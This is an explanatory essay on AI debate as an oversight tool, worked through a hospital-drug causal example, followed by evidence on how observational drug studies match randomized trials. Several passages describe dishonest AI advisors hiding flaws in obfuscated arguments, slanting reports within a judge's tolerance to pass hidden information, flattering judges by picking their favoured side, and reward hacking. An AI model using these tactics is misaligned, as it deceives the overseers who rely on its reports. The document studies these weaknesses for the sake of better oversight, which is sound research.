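A short debate can settle a question that would take the judge far too long to answer alone. Suppose the advisor reports that 400 of the 5,000 untreated hospital patients died, and the judge has time to read only one chart. The advisor splits the patients into two halves and gives a count of deaths for each, and the judge checks that the counts add up to 400. If 400 is wrong, at least one of the two counts is also wrong, and the opponent, which has read every chart, points to it. The advisor then splits that half in the same way. After at most 13 splits, the advisor and the opponent disagree about whether a single patient died, and the judge reads that patient's chart. Irving and colleagues use the same method to check a count of prime numbers.

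In complexity theory terms, a judge who can only make quick checks could decide any question in the class PSPACE with the help of perfect debaters. This class includes problems that seem to need exponentially many steps. A single adviser could convince the same judge only of answers that have a short proof. In a small experiment, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random, and 89% when two debaters, one arguing for a false digit, took turns choosing them.

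Now suppose the advisor claims that only 250 of the 5,000 untreated patients would have died if they had taken the drug. That is true in world A and false in world B, where the number is 400. The splitting works as before and ends with one untreated patient, but no chart can show whether that patient would have died on the drug. Irving and colleagues describe a simpler case in which two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

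### What the guarantee needs

The 2018 argument assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol for debaters with more realistic limits. One system carries out a long piece of work and reports every step, and the other may stop it at any step it thinks is wrong. If the second system never objects, the conclusion stands. If it does object, the judge checks only the disputed step, using human judgment or outside data, and that verdict decides the debate.

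One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. The reporting system leaves one out and estimates a 75% chance that a human would see such a flaw in it. If the other system objects, human raters need to read only that study. The reporting system wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

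Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest system reporting a true result wins at least 60% of the time, whatever its opponent does, and that a dishonest system reporting a false result wins at most 40% of the time against an honest opponent. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens this gap. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for a very broad class of problems, the number of items in a debate that the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the size of the question.

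The guarantee holds only if every dispute can end in a question that people or data can answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit their theorems to work that a human could have verified by reading all of it. They leave open what happens when the human answers are wrong.

It also requires that small errors do not swing the result. Formally, there must be a modest number K such that, if the probability of each answer shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final conclusion shifts by less than K × ε. The number of answers the judge must collect about the disputed step grows with K². (Even when K is 1, the published protocol calls for millions of answers, so it is a proof of principle rather than something to run as written.)

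Causal arguments can easily fail this requirement. In the earlier ten-variable graph, 70 assumptions remained after the order of events had settled the rest. If each has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all 70 are true is 0.99⁷⁰, or 49%. If each has a 98% chance, it is 24%. Few people can tell a 98% chance from a 99% chance, so a debate cannot safely establish a conclusion that needs all 70. A conclusion that needs only three of them is much safer, because the chance that all three are true is 97% or 94%.

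A dishonest advisor can exploit this weakness by breaking an easy question into many hard pieces. Its opponent may know that a flaw exists but be unable to find it, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, put the burden on the advisor. The opponent only gives a probability for each piece, and the advisor has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the opponent wins. However, the protocol also rejects correct arguments that depend on small changes in the probabilities. The exact condition is delicate, and an earlier version of the main theorem contained an error that three of the researchers found and fixed.

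### A debate about the hospital drug

Suppose the overseer asks a second AI, the critic, to dispute the advisor's claim that the hospital drug saves lives. Both AIs have the full records, which include age and diagnoses but not frailty. The following debate is invented.

The critic first objects that the advisor adjusted for hospital stays during the year of follow-up, which the drug itself may affect. The advisor replies that adjusting for more variables is safer. The overseer runs the advisor's graph through a checking program, which rejects the adjustment. The advisor drops the variable, and its estimate rises from 2 to 3 deaths prevented per 100 patients.

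Next, the critic suggests that some of the untreated patients died before a doctor could prescribe anything. The advisor says that doctors made the treatment decision on the day of diagnosis, when follow-up also started. The overseer has a clerk pull the charts of 50 untreated patients who died. The dates match the advisor's account, so the critic loses this point.

The critic then argues that, among patients of the same age with the same diagnoses, frailty may have been twice as common in those who didn't take the drug, and that it may multiply the risk of death by six. If so, frailty could explain the recorded risk ratio of 0.625 even if the drug had no effect. The advisor answers that age and diagnoses already capture most of frailty. It estimates that any remaining frailty is at most 1.3 times as common among the untreated and at most doubles the risk of death. The bounding factor is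 then 1.3 × 2 / (1.3 + 2 − 1) = 1.13, so the true risk ratio is at most 0.71 and the drug still works. The critic replies that doctors easily notice frailty but rarely record it. The advisor cites a hospital that measured frailty and found little difference between the groups, but the critic objects that the hospital's patients were younger.

| Dispute | Kind | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to adjust for later hospital stays | Logic | A proof from the graph |
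| When follow-up began | Recorded fact | The charts |
| How common and how deadly frailty was in each group | Strength of an unmeasured confounder | Nothing available |

Both sides do the arithmetic on frailty correctly and differ only in the numbers they use. The advisor's conclusion is right in world A, and the critic's is right in world B. But the debaters have the same records and outside knowledge in both worlds, so they would make the same statements in both, even if they were smarter or had more rounds. A judge who hears only the debate therefore cannot tell the worlds apart, and one who always gives the same verdict on the same debate will be wrong in one of them.

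The judge can only decide whose numbers are more plausible for this disease and these doctors. That judgment may be sensible, especially if the judge knows such patients, but the theorems about debate no longer support it.

The judge could also refuse to pick a winner. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. The critic could show this by writing out world B in full, so that the judge can check that it reproduces every recorded number. But a critic can build such a world for any observational study, including the studies of smoking and lung cancer. Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. The overseer could limit how strong the critic's hidden trait may be, but choosing the limit requires another judgment about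 what is plausible.

The challenge still helps the overseer. The advisor had reported only that treatment was as good as random among similar patients. The overseer can now show a ward doctor a named trait and two competing estimates of its strength. The critic can also draw a rival graph, and the overseer can rerun the identification check on it.

A good critic will also look for signs of the hidden trait in the records. If it finds that the untreated patients broke more hips, an outcome the drug cannot affect, the debaters have a recorded fact to argue about. Otherwise, it can name the measurement that would help most, such as a frailty score for every new patient.

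### Experiments on questions with known answers

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with a single advisor on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The 68 human judges, half with mainstream and half with skeptical views on COVID-19, first gave their own answers. They then heard either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. In both formats, the judges could ask questions and the AI systems had reference sources. Each format had 448 sessions.

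| Judges' accuracy | Before debate | After debate | Before single advisor | After single advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Overall, judges ended up right 10 percentage points more often with debate than with a single advisor, although the difference among skeptical judges could be due to chance. Much of the overall difference comes from how often the single advisor was wrong. The detailed results imply that judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the advisor argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for the falsehood. If judges reacted the same way to an advisor that chose its own side, that advisor would beat debate once it was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful when the overseer has little reason to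 trust the advisor.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compares debate with a single advisor, using a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, and the researchers knew the answers. They recruited 507 people for five versions of the experiment, with roughly equal numbers starting with true and false beliefs about the general topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advisor, which again argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

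The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may only reflect people giving up a false belief and choosing again. After the sessions, the debate group was 9 points ahead of the single-advisor group.

AI judges began with far more knowledge than the people did, and most gained little or nothing from the same debates:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
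|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. An overseer who plans to hand the judging to a cheaper model should first test that model on questions with known answers.

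*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) gives one explanation for such mixed results. The study tested debate as a source of training rewards, where a judge's mistakes would teach a model bad habits. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Test cases or hidden solutions supplied the right verdict. The researchers compared this with the same set-up without the critic, and scored judges by giving equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

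The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. It made no difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a well-supported hypothesis. In the pairings that did not benefit, judges did much less checking of their own after the critic gave its objections. Later rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit, so an overseer can get most of the benefit from one independent critique.

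Debate can also be used to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies models that learn from an AI judge's verdicts. Such models can reward hack, which means winning the judge's approval without doing the task properly. Carro and colleagues describe the paper as the first evidence that training by debate reduces reward hacking, but they also cite a study of mathematical reasoning in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

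The experiment closest to an advisor's work is *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), which used 10,112 formal causal questions from the CLadder benchmark. Each question supplies the causal graph and the relevant probabilities, so a program can compute the right answer. In a debate without a judge, one model answers yes or no and gives its reasoning, and another looks for flaws. If they agree, the debate ends. Otherwise, they exchange up to two more replies, and either may change its answer.

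In one question, talent and effort both help students get into elite institutions, and among those admitted the two have a correlation of −0.66. DeepSeek-R1 concluded that talent affects effort. Qwen3 replied that the correlation arises only because the data cover admitted students, and DeepSeek-R1 conceded. (The hospital that admitted everyone on a useless drug produced the same kind of error.)

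Debate raised Qwen3's accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0% to 87.5%. The largest gains came on counterfactual questions, where Qwen3 went from 71.5% to 80.4% and DeepSeek-R1 from 67.9% to 80.0%. Both were small open models from 2025, so current systems may make fewer of these mistakes even without debate.

### What these results imply for questions without answers

All four experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy. In the COVID-19 and technology experiments, the facts were already established. In the programming and logic tasks, a program could check the solution. In CRAwDAD, the graph was correct by definition, so the models never had to argue about whether it omitted a confounder. These results are good evidence that a critic can expose errors of logic and errors about recorded facts, but they provide little evidence about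 disputes like the one over frailty.

The condition that Elasky and colleagues identified suggests that debate would do worse when the judge cannot verify the debaters' statements. A judge can rerun a proof or open a chart, but can only decide whether to believe a statement about how many untreated patients were frail.

In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no agreed answers against which to calculate a judge's accuracy. When the models were given a description of the judge and could choose a side, they tended to pick the one the judge seemed likely to favour, even though it conflicted with views they had given earlier. If advisors behave the same way, an overseer who has voiced a suspicion about frailty may hear it repeated back. Overseers should therefore assign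 the sides and keep their own opinions out of the prompt. They should also have both sides write at the same time, because the system that spoke second in the study had an advantage.

### How a debate can mislead the judge

A debate can push judges further toward what they already believe, even when the belief is false. In the 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic before it judged. After the debate, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Among people, combining several independent votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any method. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again did not improve accuracy further.

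A debater's style can also sway verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. Both debaters had to stick to the facts of the story, but in most debates one side also used padding, jargon, fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader. This manipulative style shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers gave it to the truthful side as often as to the other. They had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge beforehand, so ordinary rhetoric may matter less.

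Shared errors are harder to notice because they produce no dispute. In CRAwDAD, the two models ended up disagreeing on only 148 of the 10,112 questions, but about one in nine final answers was wrong, so most of the wrong answers were mistakes both models had settled on. They also became more confident once they agreed. Vamosi and Forkert chose two different models to reduce shared bias, but the models were related, since the version of DeepSeek-R1 they used was built on an older Qwen model.

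Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that many models accepted rumours when the true reports they had read suggested a connection without establishing it. Majority votes and AI judges that reviewed the same reports still accepted more than half of the rumours. Accuracy rose by 6 to 29 points when models received the result of a separate check on whether any report directly supported the claim. An overseer can likewise ask which record or study directly supports each link in the advisor's causal explanation.

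Panels of different models give some protection. In seven-judge panels made up of one model, Carro and colleagues found that outvoted judges with the right answer abandoned it in 16.5% of cases, while those with the wrong answer corrected it in only 8.6%. In panels of different models, 11.1% abandoned the right answer and 27.8% corrected the wrong one. But even unrelated models were trained on much of the same medical literature. If that literature rarely mentions frailty as a reason for withholding the drug, the advisor and the critic may both overlook it. The overseer should therefore ask a ward doctor for possible confounders before showing the doctor the debate.

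A debater can also mislead while saying only true things, which a fact-checker would not catch. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision, in 160 invented scenarios that included healthcare and public policy. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to enrol. The goal hardly changed which facts the models included, but it changed how they presented them. They moved favourable facts ahead of unfavourable ones and chose wording that suited the institution better. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900".

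An opposing debater can supply a fact that the advisor left out, but it may be unable to win a dispute over emphasis. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse the freedom this gives a debater in the protocol where the judge checks only a challenged step. The judge has to tolerate small differences between a reported probability and the human answer, so a debater can slant every report by less than the tolerance and still win. They prove that such slanting can convey information about a matter the debate is not supposed to decide, and that the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when every report is within the tolerance and the verdict is correct.

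Suppose the advisor rates the quality of 100 earlier studies of the hospital drug, and its ratings are 5 points too high for studies that favour the drug and 5 points too low for the rest. If one human rating typically varies by 20 points, challenging any single rating would not expose the slant. But averaged over all 100 studies, the random variation shrinks to 2 points, and a consistent 5-point slant in the drug's favour stands out. Holland and colleagues propose a similar check, in which the opponent looks for discrepancies that persist over many rounds. This leaves less room for slanting, but it requires more work from the judge and covers only the kind of slant they studied. To limit the effect of order and wording, the overseer can also have both sides agree on a plain list of the recorded facts, and read it before either argument.

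## How well observational drug studies have matched randomized trials

When a debate depends on how many of the untreated hospital patients were frail, the overseer can still ask how often studies like the advisor's have been right. For some drugs, researchers have both an observational estimate and a randomized trial of the same question. The gap between the two results reflects the combined errors in the observational study, including those from confounders nobody thought to name. If studies of a certain kind have usually come close to the trials, the overseer has a reason to trust the next one.

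Suppose 100 past studies used similar records and methods and found a large benefit, and trials later confirmed 70 of those findings. An overseer who knew nothing else about the hospital drug could start from a 70% chance that it works. That estimate would be unreliable if doctors choose patients for this drug in an unusual way, or if the hospital records less about its patients than the databases used in the 100 studies.

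### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The best-known disagreement concerns hormones taken after menopause. Grodstein, Stampfer and colleagues (1996), in *Postmenopausal estrogen and progestin use and the risk of cardiovascular disease*, followed 59,337 women in the Nurses' Health Study for up to 16 years. After adjustment, women who took estrogen with progestin had 0.39 times the risk of major coronary heart disease of women who took no hormones (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.78). The E-value is 4.6 for that estimate but only 1.9 for the upper confidence limit. Other studies also found lower risk, and *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 pooled analysis that put the relative risk for combined hormones at 0.66. US prescriptions for hormone therapy had already more than doubled between 1982 and 1992, partly because people expected such benefits.

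The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to combined hormones or a placebo. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reported a hazard ratio for heart disease of 1.24 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.54) overall and 1.81 in the first year. Each year, there were 39 cases per 10,000 women taking hormones and 33 per 10,000 taking the placebo. The trial's safety board had recommended stopping it early because the overall risks exceeded the benefits. An AI advisor that relied on the earlier studies would have recommended hormones to prevent heart disease, although they probably increased the risk slightly.

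The Women's Health Initiative also followed women who decided for themselves whether to take hormones. Prentice, Langer and colleagues (2005), in *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, compared 53,054 of these women with those in the trial. After adjustment for age, the hazard ratios for heart disease, stroke and blood clots were 39% to 48% lower in the observational group. Much of the gap arose because the trial followed women from their first pill, while many women in the observational group had already taken hormones for years. The hazard ratios tended to fall with time since starting. After the analysts adjusted for this and for confounding, the two designs gave similar results, though some difference remained for stroke.

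*Combined Analysis of Women's Health Initiative Observational and Clinical Trial Data* (Prentice, Langer and colleagues, 2006) compared the two designs' results for estrogen alone. The age-adjusted hazard ratio for heart disease was 0.68 in the observational group and 0.96 in the trial, so the observational ratio was 71% of the trial ratio. Adjusting for weight, education, smoking and other recorded traits raised this only to 77%. Among the estrogen users in the observational group, 42% had taken it for at least 15 years and fewer than 7% for less than two. Comparing women at the same time since starting estrogen brought the two designs into fair agreement.

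Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study as a series of emulated trials, each comparing women who had just started combined hormones with women who had not. The hazard ratio was 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) in the first two years and 0.96 over the whole follow-up. They concluded that differences in time since menopause and in length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining discrepancy with the trial. Part of the original gap therefore arose because the two studies measured effects in different women over different periods, not because of bias.

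A Swedish emulation from 2024, *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, also compared women who started hormones with women who did not. Its hazard ratio for ischaemic heart disease with oral estrogen and progestin was 1.21 (1.00 to 1.46), close to the trial's 1.24.

These reanalyses are good evidence that the design caused much of the error, but weaker evidence that a careful analyst would have avoided it, because everyone involved already knew the trial's result. Hormones were not the only case where trials failed to confirm an apparent benefit. According to *Results of Observational Studies*, the Nurses' Health Study linked a high intake of folate to a 31% lower risk of heart disease and beta-carotene to a 26% lower risk. Pooled trials found reductions of 1% and 4%, neither distinguishable from zero. The study's result for aspirin did agree with the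 trials.

### Thirty-two trials copied in insurance records

A fair test needs many drugs and a design that nobody can adjust after seeing the result. RCT-DUPLICATE, funded by the US Food and Drug Administration, came closer to this than any earlier effort. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the project's attempts to copy 32 drug trials, 30 finished and two still running, using three databases of US insurance claims.

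The researchers picked trials that they might be able to reproduce with claims data. The records had to show the treatment, the outcome, the main eligibility criteria and the important confounders, and had to contain enough patients. For each trial, the researchers wrote a protocol, checked the size and balance of the groups without looking at outcomes by treatment, and registered the protocol publicly. They compared outcomes only after registering it. They matched new users of each drug on the propensity score, a patient's estimated probability of receiving one drug rather than the other, given more than 100 recorded characteristics. Nobody takes a placebo in ordinary care, so for ten trials they replaced the placebo group with users of another drug that they expected to have no effect on the outcome.

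They had chosen three yes-or-no measures of agreement in advance:

- **Significance:** both estimates and their intervals fall on the same side of no effect. A pair also counts as a partial match if both results meet the trial's criterion for showing that a drug is no worse than its comparator.
- **Estimate:** the database estimate falls inside the trial's 95% confidence interval.
- **Standardized difference:** the gap is no larger than chance would usually produce. With θ for the logarithm of a hazard ratio and s for its standard error, z = (θ_trial − θ_database) / √(s²_trial + s²_database) must lie between −1.96 and 1.96.

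| | All 32 trials | 16 closely copied | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of estimates (95% interval) | 0.82 (0.64 to 0.91) | 0.93 (0.79 to 0.97) | 0.53 (0.00 to 0.83) |
| Significance agrees, fully or partly | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate agrees | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Standardized difference agrees | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The correlation is quoted more often than the other figures but is the least useful to an overseer. It shows whether drugs with larger effects in the trials also had larger effects in the databases, and it would be perfect even if every database study doubled the logarithm of the true ratio. It also depends heavily on a few pairs, since removing one or two possible outliers gave overall correlations between 0.44 and 0.86.

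The standardized difference has the opposite weakness, because imprecise studies pass it easily. In DAPA-CKD, a trial of a kidney disease treatment, the drug cut the risk by 39%. The database study estimated a 20% reduction, with an interval running from a 48% reduction to a 26% increase, yet the two results still count as agreeing on this measure.

Wang and Schneeweiss separated the closely copied trials from the others after the results were known. A trial counted as closely copied if the comparison drug and the outcome were reasonably well captured and it had none of four features: treatment that began in hospital, where insurance claims do not record drugs; a preliminary phase that selected patients who responded to one of the treatments; a requirement to stop existing treatment at randomization; and an effect that appeared only after a long delay. These are all sensible reasons for a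 copy to fail, but people who know which pairs disagreed can usually find something that most of them share. The correlation of 0.93 therefore probably overstates how well the next close copy will match its trial.

### A match and two misses

LEADER, a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide, found that it reduced heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, with a hazard ratio of 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97). In the claims data, the ratio before matching was 0.57, which would have suggested a benefit more than three times as large. Matching on the recorded characteristics brought it to 0.82 (0.76 to 0.87). The logarithms of 0.87 and 0.82 differ by 0.059, the standard errors are 0.056 and 0.035, and so

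z = 0.059 / √(0.056² + 0.035²) = 0.9

The two studies agree on all three measures. Adjustment removed about 86% of the original gap on a log scale, but only the trial could show that so little bias remained.

The PARADIGM-HF trial compared the heart failure drug sacubitril–valsartan with an older drug, enalapril. The trial's hazard ratio was 0.80 (0.73 to 0.87), while the database study's was 1.02 (0.91 to 1.14), a standardized difference of −3.4. An advisor that used the claims data would have reported no benefit over enalapril, although the drug reduced the hazard by about a fifth in the trial. Matching moved the database estimate further from the trial's, from 0.95 to 1.02.

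The mismatch could have several causes. The trial took patients off their existing treatment and first tested whether they could tolerate the study drugs, neither of which happens in ordinary care. The insurance claims also identified the outcome imprecisely. If half of the recorded events are really something that the drug cannot prevent, a true ratio of 0.80 would appear as 0.90. That alone would not produce 1.02, and Wang and Schneeweiss say that such causes are hard to separate. The study's control outcome, major bleeding, did not reveal a problem. It should have been about equally common with both drugs, and it was, with a ratio of 1.08 (0.78 to 1.50).

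SAVOR-TIMI is closer to world B. The trial found that the diabetes drug saxagliptin had no effect on cardiovascular events (a ratio of 1.00), but the database study found a ratio of 0.81 (0.76 to 0.86) after matching. The database study used a much cheaper, older class of drugs in place of placebo. The researchers had expected confounding by income and social position, which claims data capture poorly. Matching on more than 100 characteristics moved the ratio from 0.65 to 0.81, but saxagliptin still appeared to prevent about a fifth of these events.

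Across the project, 83% of the 35 control outcomes gave the expected result. The controls failed for six trials, but in five of those the database results still agreed well with the trial. In this small sample, the controls did little to distinguish database studies that matched their trials from those that didn't.

The trials are imperfect benchmarks too. The two EINSTEIN trials tested rivaroxaban, a blood thinner, one in patients with clots in the leg veins and the other in patients with clots in the lungs. The ratio was 0.68 in the leg-vein trial and 0.75 in the matching database study. For lung clots, it was 1.12 in the trial and 0.67 in the database study. Both tr’s ratios had wide intervals. The lung-clot database study did not match its trial on two of the three measures, but chance in the trial may be partly responsible.

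### Forecasts of trials that had not finished

For the 30 completed trials, the researchers knew each trial's result before they designed the observational copy. Registration stopped them from changing the analysis after seeing their own estimate, but not from designing it with the trial's result in mind. *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* recommends finishing the observational analysis before the trial reports, so that nobody can adjust the data to match the trial's result.

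The RCT-DUPLICATE team did this for seven trials, including the two unfinished ones among the original 32. Slides from Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026), held in April, give the results:

| Trial | Forecast from the databases | Trial result | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA (diabetes) | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.05) | 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14) | 0.7 |
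| SEPRA (diabetes) | 1.30 (1.16 to 1.44) | 1.16 (0.89 to 1.51) | −0.8 |
| SOUL (diabetes) | 0.85 (0.73 to 1.00) | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.96) | 0.1 |
| PRONOUNCE (prostate cancer) | 1.35 (0.94 to 1.93) | 1.28 (0.59 to 2.79) | −0.1 |
| GRADE (diabetes) | 1.01 (0.87 to 1.17) | 0.79 (0.72 to 0.88) | −2.6 |
| COBRRA-VTE (blood clots) | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 0.44 (0.31 to 0.63) | −2.1 |
| COBRRA-AF (irregular heartbeat) | 0.69 (0.66 to 0.71) | Still running | |

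Four of the six forecasts with results agreed with their trials, as measured by the standardized difference, and those for GRADE and COBRRA-VTE did not. SOUL is the most impressive success, because adjustment moved the ratio from 0.54 to within 0.01 of the trial's result. PRONOUNCE is a much weaker success, because the trial stopped early and its interval is so wide that any forecast between about 0.54 and 3.0, with the same precision, would have counted as agreement.

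The team had rated its study of COBRRA-VTE as a close copy of the trial, but the result still failed to match. The miss was borderline, because another slide gives the trial's ratio as 0.46, which would put the standardized difference almost exactly at the cutoff. For GRADE, the presenters pointed to differences in dosing and in how the outcome was measured in the records.

Both misses understated a real difference between treatments, so neither would have led an advisor to promise a benefit that did not exist. Six attempts are too few to support strong conclusions from that pattern or from the success rate. With four successes in six, the 95% interval for the true rate is 22% to 96%.

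### Reviews across medicine

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It reviews 49 studies covering 106 pairs of a trial and its emulation, 99 of them about drugs. The correlation between trial and emulation results was 0.58, well below RCT-DUPLICATE's 0.82. The two results agreed by standardized difference in 79% of pairs, and the emulation's estimate fell inside the trial's confidence interval in 69%.

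On average, the emulations had almost no bias. Dividing each emulation's ratio by its trial's ratio and pooling the results gave 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03). But an overseer has to judge one drug, and an average across 106 pairs hides errors that cancel out. In 83% of pairs, the two ratios were within a factor of 1.43 of each other. If the hospital study overstated its drug's benefit by that factor, the true ratio would be 0.89 instead of 0.625, which is still a benefit. The advisor's claim would therefore look fairly good if the hospital study were typical of these pairs, but it is not typical if the hospital recorded little more than age and diagnoses.

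The review partially tests the split that RCT-DUPLICATE made after the fact. Using nearly the same criteria, it classed 62 pairs as close copies, and their correlation was 0.83. This supports the idea that close copying helps, although the gain is smaller than RCT-DUPLICATE's 0.93 suggests. The test is also not fully independent, since 29 of the review's 106 pairs came from RCT-DUPLICATE itself.

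Researchers disagree about how much of the gap between observational and trial results comes from differences in study design. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* analysed 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs and attributed a substantial share of the gap to three features: treatment that began in hospital, treatment stopped at randomization, and delayed effects. In the larger review, the final statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation. An overseer can therefore take some reassurance from knowing that a study has none of these features, but most of the error remains unpredictable.

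Wang, Tang and colleagues also summarise earlier reviews, which were not limited to emulations. Anglemyer and colleagues found little average difference between the results of observational studies and trials. In another review, 78% of observational studies of covid-19 treatments agreed with pooled trial results. Hemkens and colleagues looked only at studies of routine health records published before the corresponding trial. Across 16 comparisons, these studies exaggerated reductions in deaths, and the ratio of trial to observational results averaged 1.31 (1.03 to 1.65). Applying that correction to the hospital drug's estimate would raise it from 0.625 to 0.82.

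The Hemkens result is especially relevant because an AI advisor, like those researchers, has to give an answer before any trial has reported. Every emulation in the 2026 review came after the trial it copied was published, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol. Their smaller average bias may be due to better designs, but it may also be due to researchers knowing the trial's result or being reluctant to publish emulations that failed to match it. The six forecasts are the best evidence for deciding between these explanations, but there are too few of them to settle the question.

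### Benchmark, expand, calibrate

An overseer can get more specific evidence if a trial has tested the same treatment for a related question. In *Benchmarking Observational Analyses Before Using Them to Address Questions* (2022), Matthews, Dahabreh and colleagues first used observational data to imitate a Swedish trial of removing clots from the heart's arteries during a heart attack. Like the trial, their analysis found no difference in deaths or further heart attacks after one year. They then used the same design to estimate effects over three years and in groups of patients the trial had largely missed.

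Wang, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark, Expand, and Calibration (BenchExCal) Trial Emulation Approach*, add a correction for the error observed in the first comparison. Let θ̂₁ be the log hazard ratio from the completed trial and θ̂₁* the one from its database copy. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Benchmark.** Copy the completed trial and measure the divergence, ξ̂₁ = θ̂₁* − θ̂₁.
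2. **Expand.** Apply the same data, definitions and analysis to the new question, which gives θ̂₂*. No trial result θ̂₂ exists.
3. **Calibrate.** Assume a similar divergence in the new study, rescaled by the standard errors s of the two database estimates, ξ̂₂ = ξ̂₁ × s(θ̂₂*) / s(θ̂₁*), and subtract it: corrected estimate = θ̂₂* − ξ̂₂.

(The published formula adds ξ̂₂, but with the divergence defined this way the correction has to subtract it.) The variance of the corrected estimate is

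s²(θ̂₂*) + [s²(θ̂₁) + s²(θ̂₁*)] × s²(θ̂₂*) / s²(θ̂₁*)

The second term makes the interval wider, because the divergence is itself uncertain.

Suppose a trial has tested the hospital drug in a related disease and found a ratio of 0.80, while a database copy of that trial gave 0.70. The divergence is ln 0.70 − ln 0.80 = −0.13. If each log ratio has a standard error of 0.08, the corrected log ratio for the new disease is −0.47 + 0.13 = −0.34, or a ratio of 0.71. The interval widens from 0.54–0.73 to about 0.54–0.94, so the drug no longer meets the overseer's rule that the whole interval must lie below 0.9. The tipping point, at which the divergence would explain the whole benefit, is a divergence 3.5 times as large in the new disease as in the old one.

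The rescaling can correct too little for bias when a study is large. If the new study had a million patients instead of 10,000, its standard error would be a tenth as large, and the formula would shrink the correction to a tenth as well. The corrected ratio would be 0.63, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.65, even in world B, where the bias would be just as large as before. The overseer should therefore also ask for the result without rescaling.

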